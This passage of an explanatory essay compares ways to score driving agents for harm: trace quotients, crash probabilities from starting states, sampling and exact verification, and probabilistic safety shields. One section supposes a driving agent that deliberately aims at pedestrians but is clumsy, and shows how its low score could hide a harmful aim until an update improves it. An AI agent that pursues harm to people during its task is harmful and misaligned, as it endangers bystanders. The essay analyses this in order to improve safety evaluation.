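B and C rank in the opposite order by score over the trace Far, Near. C, who brakes in Far and accelerates in Near, has a quotient of 0.5. B, who coasts in Far and brakes in Near, has a quotient of 0.167.

Averaging the equation over the two states shows what the trace quotient is ranking. The average P_min is 0.18 and the average scope is 0.72, so a driver's average crash probability is 0.18 + 0.72 × ρ(τ), which is 0.30 for B and 0.54 for C. These would be the true crash rates on a street where half of all encounters began with the pedestrian already right in front of the car. If every encounter begins in Far, 1,000 of them turn out like this on average:

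| Driver | Encounters that reach Near | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| B | 1,000 | 300 |
| C | 200 | 180 |

An investigator who opens a file only after a crash sees C's 180 failures, all of which passed through Near, but none of its 820 safe encounters. Cano Córdoba and colleagues score only traces that end in the harm, so their method samples the states that come before it, however rarely the agent enters them. That makes sense for asking how a car behaved on the day of an accident, but it is a poor sample for predicting how many accidents the car will have.

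A prediction of an agent's crash probability should weight each choice by how often the agent gets to make it. B's coasting raises the lowest achievable crash probability from 0.06 to 0.30, and B coasts in every encounter, so it adds 0.24. C's acceleration raises that probability from 0.30 to 0.90, but C reaches Near only one time in five, so it adds 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.12. Adding these amounts to the minimum of 0.06 gives crash probabilities from Far of 0.30 for B and 0.18 for C.

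The same difficulty arises in checking trained agents more generally. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) stresses that a policy shapes the distribution of states it encounters. It distinguishes step-wise checks, which test whether the policy picks an unsafe action in a given state, from multi-step checks, which follow the policy and its environment over time. A step-wise check would catch C accelerating at a pedestrian, but it would pass B unless somebody had listed coasting in Far as unsafe.

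Some of the surveyed methods go further and map every input for which a network picks an unsafe action. In one aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to do this, while a probabilistic one covered about 90% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds. Such a map would help find C's fault and retrain C. But the size of the unsafe region isn't a crash rate either, since most of the inputs the agent encounters may fall outside it.

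Whether C is safer than B depends on how often encounters begin in Near, with a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars. If a fraction q of encounters begins in Near and the rest begin in Far, B's crash probability is 0.30 whatever q is, while C's is 0.18 + 0.72q, which exceeds 0.30 when q is above one in six. Driver D, who always brakes, is safer than both at every value of q, because D's crash probability is never higher than theirs in either state and is lower overall. When one agent is at least as safe as another from every starting state, we can conclude that it is at least as safe overall without knowing how common each state is.

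### Scores from different settings

Scores from different roads can't be put in one ranking, because P_min and σ no longer match:

| Setting | P_min | P_max | Quotient | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icy hill | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Dry street | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.01 + 0.94 × 0.1 = 0.104 |

The driver on the icy hill did everything possible to avoid a crash and was still almost seven times as likely to have one. A court would rightly count that driver's quotient of 0 in its favour, but someone deciding where to send a fleet should look at the 0.70 probability of a crash.

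An agent can also get a quotient of 0 despite an earlier mistake. Suppose the car reached a junction where it could take either road, and chose the hill. If the model begins at the junction, P_min is 0.01 and P_max is 0.95, so the quotient for the same driving is (0.70 − 0.01) / 0.94 = 0.73, even though the probability of harm is still 0.70.

Another practical advantage of the probability of harm is that it doesn't depend on the comparison policies, so a manufacturer can't lower it by having cautious drivers removed from the set. The parties can still argue about the model and about what counts as harm.

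### What the three drivers' scores support

In the crosswalk experiment, the opportunistic driver ended with a quotient of 0.86, the reckless one with 0.53 and the cautious one with 0.14. Multiplying each quotient by the driver's average scope gives 0.45, 0.34 and 0.07, which is roughly how far each driver's chance of a collision was above the minimum. This assumes scope weighting across traces as well as within them. The published table doesn't include P_min, so the chance of a collision itself can't be calculated.

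The scores are good evidence that the cautious driver is much less likely to collide than the other two when starting from states like those on the traces, which all lead to a collision. They are weaker evidence that the opportunistic driver is more likely to collide than the reckless one, because the loop drew different scenarios for each.

The experiment's results don't support ranking the agents by collisions per thousand kilometres. Cano Córdoba remarks that an intentionally harmful driver would wait until the pedestrian was vulnerable, whereas a reckless one wouldn't care what the pedestrian was doing. The harmful driver might therefore drive normally between opportunities. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 crossings offer a good chance to hit somebody. The harmful driver hits a pedestrian at 90% of these and 1% of the rest, about 55 in all. The reckless driver hits one at 50% of the good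 chances and 5% of the rest, about 73 in all. These figures are invented, but the experiment doesn't rule them out.

The cautious driver would probably also have the fewest collisions with pedestrians in ordinary traffic, but showing this would require a sample of such traffic.

### What a score for one event leaves out

Even a perfectly measured probability covers only the event the investigator defined. In the crosswalk model, that event depends on distance alone, so a touch at 1 m/s counts the same as an impact at 5 m/s, which has 25 times the energy. An investigator can account for severity by defining several events, such as contact below 2 m/s and contact above it, and calculating a probability for each.

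Other harms also need their own events. A car that brakes hard whenever it detects someone on the pavement will score well on pedestrian collisions, but the cars behind may keep running into it. Reducing one risk can also raise another of the same kind. In a separate study of automated parking, Cano Córdoba checks each nearby pedestrian with a separate model, and he notes that a car might have to accelerate to avoid one pedestrian and brake to avoid another. He found no such case in his tests, where the cars were moving slowly.

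Exposure matters as much as the risk per encounter. A car with a 0.001 chance of a collision at each crossing, on a route with 50 crossings a day, will have an average of 0.05 collisions a day. A second car with a 0.002 chance at each crossing, but only 10 crossings a day, will average 0.02. If the cars were assigned their routes, the first car is still the better driver. It is also already on the right route, because swapping the routes would raise the total for the two cars from 0.07 collisions a day to 0.11.

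Finally, a score applies only to one version of the agent in one environment. This matters most for an agent that aims at harm and is bad at it. For example, a driver in the hand model might want to hit the pedestrian but notice them with probability only 0.1 at each step. When it notices them, it acts like A, coasting in Far and accelerating in Near. Otherwise it brakes, which is its default near crossings. Its crash probability from Near is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36. From Far it reaches Near with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, so it crashes with probability 0.28 × 0.36 ≈ 0.10.

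| Driver | Crash probability from Far | Quotient for the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Clumsy, aims at the pedestrian | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| B, competent but careless | 0.30 | 0.167 |

The clumsy driver is the less dangerous of the two for now. Its quotient is low because its aim has little effect on what the car does, and so does little damage. But a routine camera update could make it as dangerous as B once it notices the pedestrian about 43% of the time. If it always notices the pedestrian, it becomes A, with a crash probability of 0.90. The same update would not make B worse, and might make it brake sooner. If an agent is going to improve, its aim may matter more than its present accident rate, and a low quotient is weak evidence that the aim is harmless.

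### Computing a safety comparison

A direct comparison needs a stated distribution of starting states, a list of harms, a time limit, and a probability with a margin of error for each harm and each agent. The starting states should come from ordinary operation, such as a random sample of the moments when a pedestrian first came within 50 m of a car. If they come from only one car's logs, they will reflect the situations that car gets into. Starting each run early in the encounter reduces this problem, because the later states then result from each agent's own actions.

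If the model is small enough to check exactly, one calculation is enough. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that one can always replace a distribution of starting states with a single new state, whose only action leads to each of them with the probability the distribution assigns it. The agent's reachability probability from that new state is the figure the city wants. The quotient at that state can also safely be used to rank agents, since they all share the same P_min and σ.

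For larger models, the investigator can run each agent in a simulator and count the harms, as in estimating P_π. With 1,000 runs each, the four drivers would have about these crash rates on two streets, with 95% margins:

| Driver | 5% of encounters begin in Near | 30% begin in Near |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 ± 0.02 | 0.90 ± 0.02 |
| B | 0.30 ± 0.03 | 0.30 ± 0.03 |
| C | 0.22 ± 0.03 | 0.40 ± 0.03 |
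| D | 0.07 ± 0.02 | 0.13 ± 0.02 |

C is safer than B on the first street and more dangerous on the second. A thousand runs are enough to tell them apart on either street, because crashes are far more common in the hand model than in reality. If an agent gets through 1,000 runs without a crash, its true crash rate could still be as high as 0.003 at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 runs without a crash. Marzari and colleagues list rare events over long periods among the open problems in verifying trained policies. They add that most methods assume the dynamics are known or accurately approximated, while real environments differ from the model and keep changing.

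Exact checking handles rare events more easily than sampling does, since it can compute a probability of 0.00001 as readily as one of 0.1. *RECREG* (2026), which describes a system for keeping a learning agent safe, allows either exact checking or sampling with transition probabilities learned from data. But if the risk is one crash in 100,000, a small error in those probabilities can easily be larger than the risk itself.

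An average over starting states can also hide a very bad one. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes verifying a learned controller by sampling starting states from a given distribution and observing what follows. The result bounds the rate of violations over that distribution but doesn't account for the worst case. For example, C's rate of 0.22 on the first street includes a 0.90 chance of a crash whenever the pedestrian steps out in front. A comparison should report the worst starting states alongside the average, especially if they always affect the same people, such as children who cross between parked cars.

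Several recent methods try to learn more from a limited number of runs. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) constructs upper and lower bounds on the probability that a policy breaks a safety rule. The bounds can be far apart in states the agent has seldom visited, so the method trains the agent in states that might be safe but haven't been shown to be. This is sensible, but training changes the policy, so the final bounds must be calculated for the finished version. If the bounds for two agents overlap, the data don't show which is safer.

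The time limit must be the same for every agent. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026), for instance, verifies that a fixed policy stays safe to within a chosen tolerance over a chosen number of steps. If those steps take 20 seconds and the risks in each 20-second period are independent, even a tolerance of 0.001 allows a 0.16 chance of harm in an hour.

One car may hit fewer pedestrians and the other fewer cyclists. To judge which car is safer overall, somebody has to decide how much each harm matters, because probabilities alone can't settle it.

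### Safety shields

The probabilities used to judge an agent after a harm can also restrain it beforehand. A safety shield is a program that sits between an agent and its controls and blocks actions whose risk is above a limit. To find the risk of an action, it calculates the probability of harm if the agent takes that action now and behaves as safely as possible afterwards, which is Σ T(s, a, s′) × P_min(s′). With a limit of 0.30, the hand model gives:

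| State | Action | Risk | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | Brake | 0.06 | Allowed |
| Far | Coast | 0.30 | Allowed |
| Near | Brake | 0.30 | Allowed |
| Near | Accelerate | 0.90 | Blocked |

Under this shield, A drives like B and C drives like D. If the limit were 0.10, no action in Near would be acceptable. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles such states by allowing only the safest action and those nearly as safe. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a similar fallback.

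Cano Córdoba uses a relative limit instead. His shield allows an action if its chance of avoiding harm is at least λ times the best available chance, so it never blocks the safest action. However, it becomes more permissive as the best available chance falls. With λ at 0.6 and a best available chance of 0.75, it allows an action with a 0.45 chance of avoiding harm, which an absolute requirement of 0.6 would block. His own example misapplies the rule. He sets λ at 0.5 and the lowest risk of harm at 10%, then accepts an action with a 20% chance of avoiding harm, although the formula requires at least 45% (0.5 × 0.9).

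Neither kind of limit controls the total risk, because each check assumes that the agent will behave perfectly from then on. Cano Córdoba proves this with a small MDP, which can be pictured as a car looking for somewhere to park. Each trip round the block has a 10% chance of a crash and otherwise returns the car to where it started. Parking has a 1% chance of a crash. A car that makes one more trip and then parks avoids a crash with probability 0.9 × 0.99 ≈ 0.89, so a shield that requires 0.8 allows the trip. It allows the next trip for the same reason. After ten trips the chance of a crash has reached 65%, and a car that never parks is certain to crash eventually.

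Hamel-De le Court and colleagues solve this by giving the agent a risk budget, which starts as the total probability of harm that its designers will accept. With each action, the agent assigns a new budget to every state that could follow. The average of these budgets, weighted by how likely each state is, can't exceed the current budget, and no state's budget can be lower than P_min there. The researchers prove that the total risk then stays within the original limit during and after training. The proof needs the true transition probabilities and an upper bound on P_min, because an underestimate would let the agent exceed the limit.

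In the hand model, a total budget of 0.20 at Far rules out B's driving. Coasting always leads to Near, so the budget in Near would be at most 0.20, and even the safest action there has a risk of 0.30. The same budget allows C's driving, because braking leads to Near only one time in five, so the budget in Near can be as high as 1, which is enough for accelerating. The limit of 0.30 on each action allowed everything B does and blocked C's acceleration. The two kinds of shield disagree about B and C just as the probability of harm from Far and the trace quotient do.

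The budget correctly accounts for how many people get hurt, but few people would approve a car that is allowed to accelerate at a pedestrian because it seldom meets one. Designers can rule out such behaviour by combining the budget with a limit on each action.

Shields also depend on the model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the designers know the transition probabilities exactly. Its shield guarantees safety under the worst case in a set of possible values. If braking in Near leads to a crash with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4, the lowest total risk the shield can guarantee from Far is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 instead of 0.06. The guarantee fails if the true value lies outside the set.

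Cano Córdoba tested his relative shield on a self-driving car in a realistic simulation of a car park. He compared it with an automatic emergency brake in 20 scenes, each 20 seconds long with a different arrangement of pedestrians. The shield made the ride smoother, reducing average jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) from 1.00 to 0.65 m/s³, but jerk varied so much between runs that the difference is uncertain. The emergency brake was active 19% of the time on its own and 8% of the time when the shield was also installed. The average distance to pedestrians hardly changed. He reports no collision counts, explaining that he designed the scenes to end in a collision unless a safety system prevented it. The experiment therefore suggests that the shield improves comfort, but doesn't show which system is safer.

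A shield also complicates judging the agent behind it. With a limit of 0.10 on each action and the safest action as a fallback, A drives exactly like D. Its crash probability from Far is 0.06 and its quotient is 0, though the network underneath still picks the most dangerous action every time. To predict accidents, the investigator should score the car with its shield on, since that is how it will drive on the road. Scoring the network alone as well gives the crash probability if the shield fails or somebody switches it off, which is 0.90 for A.
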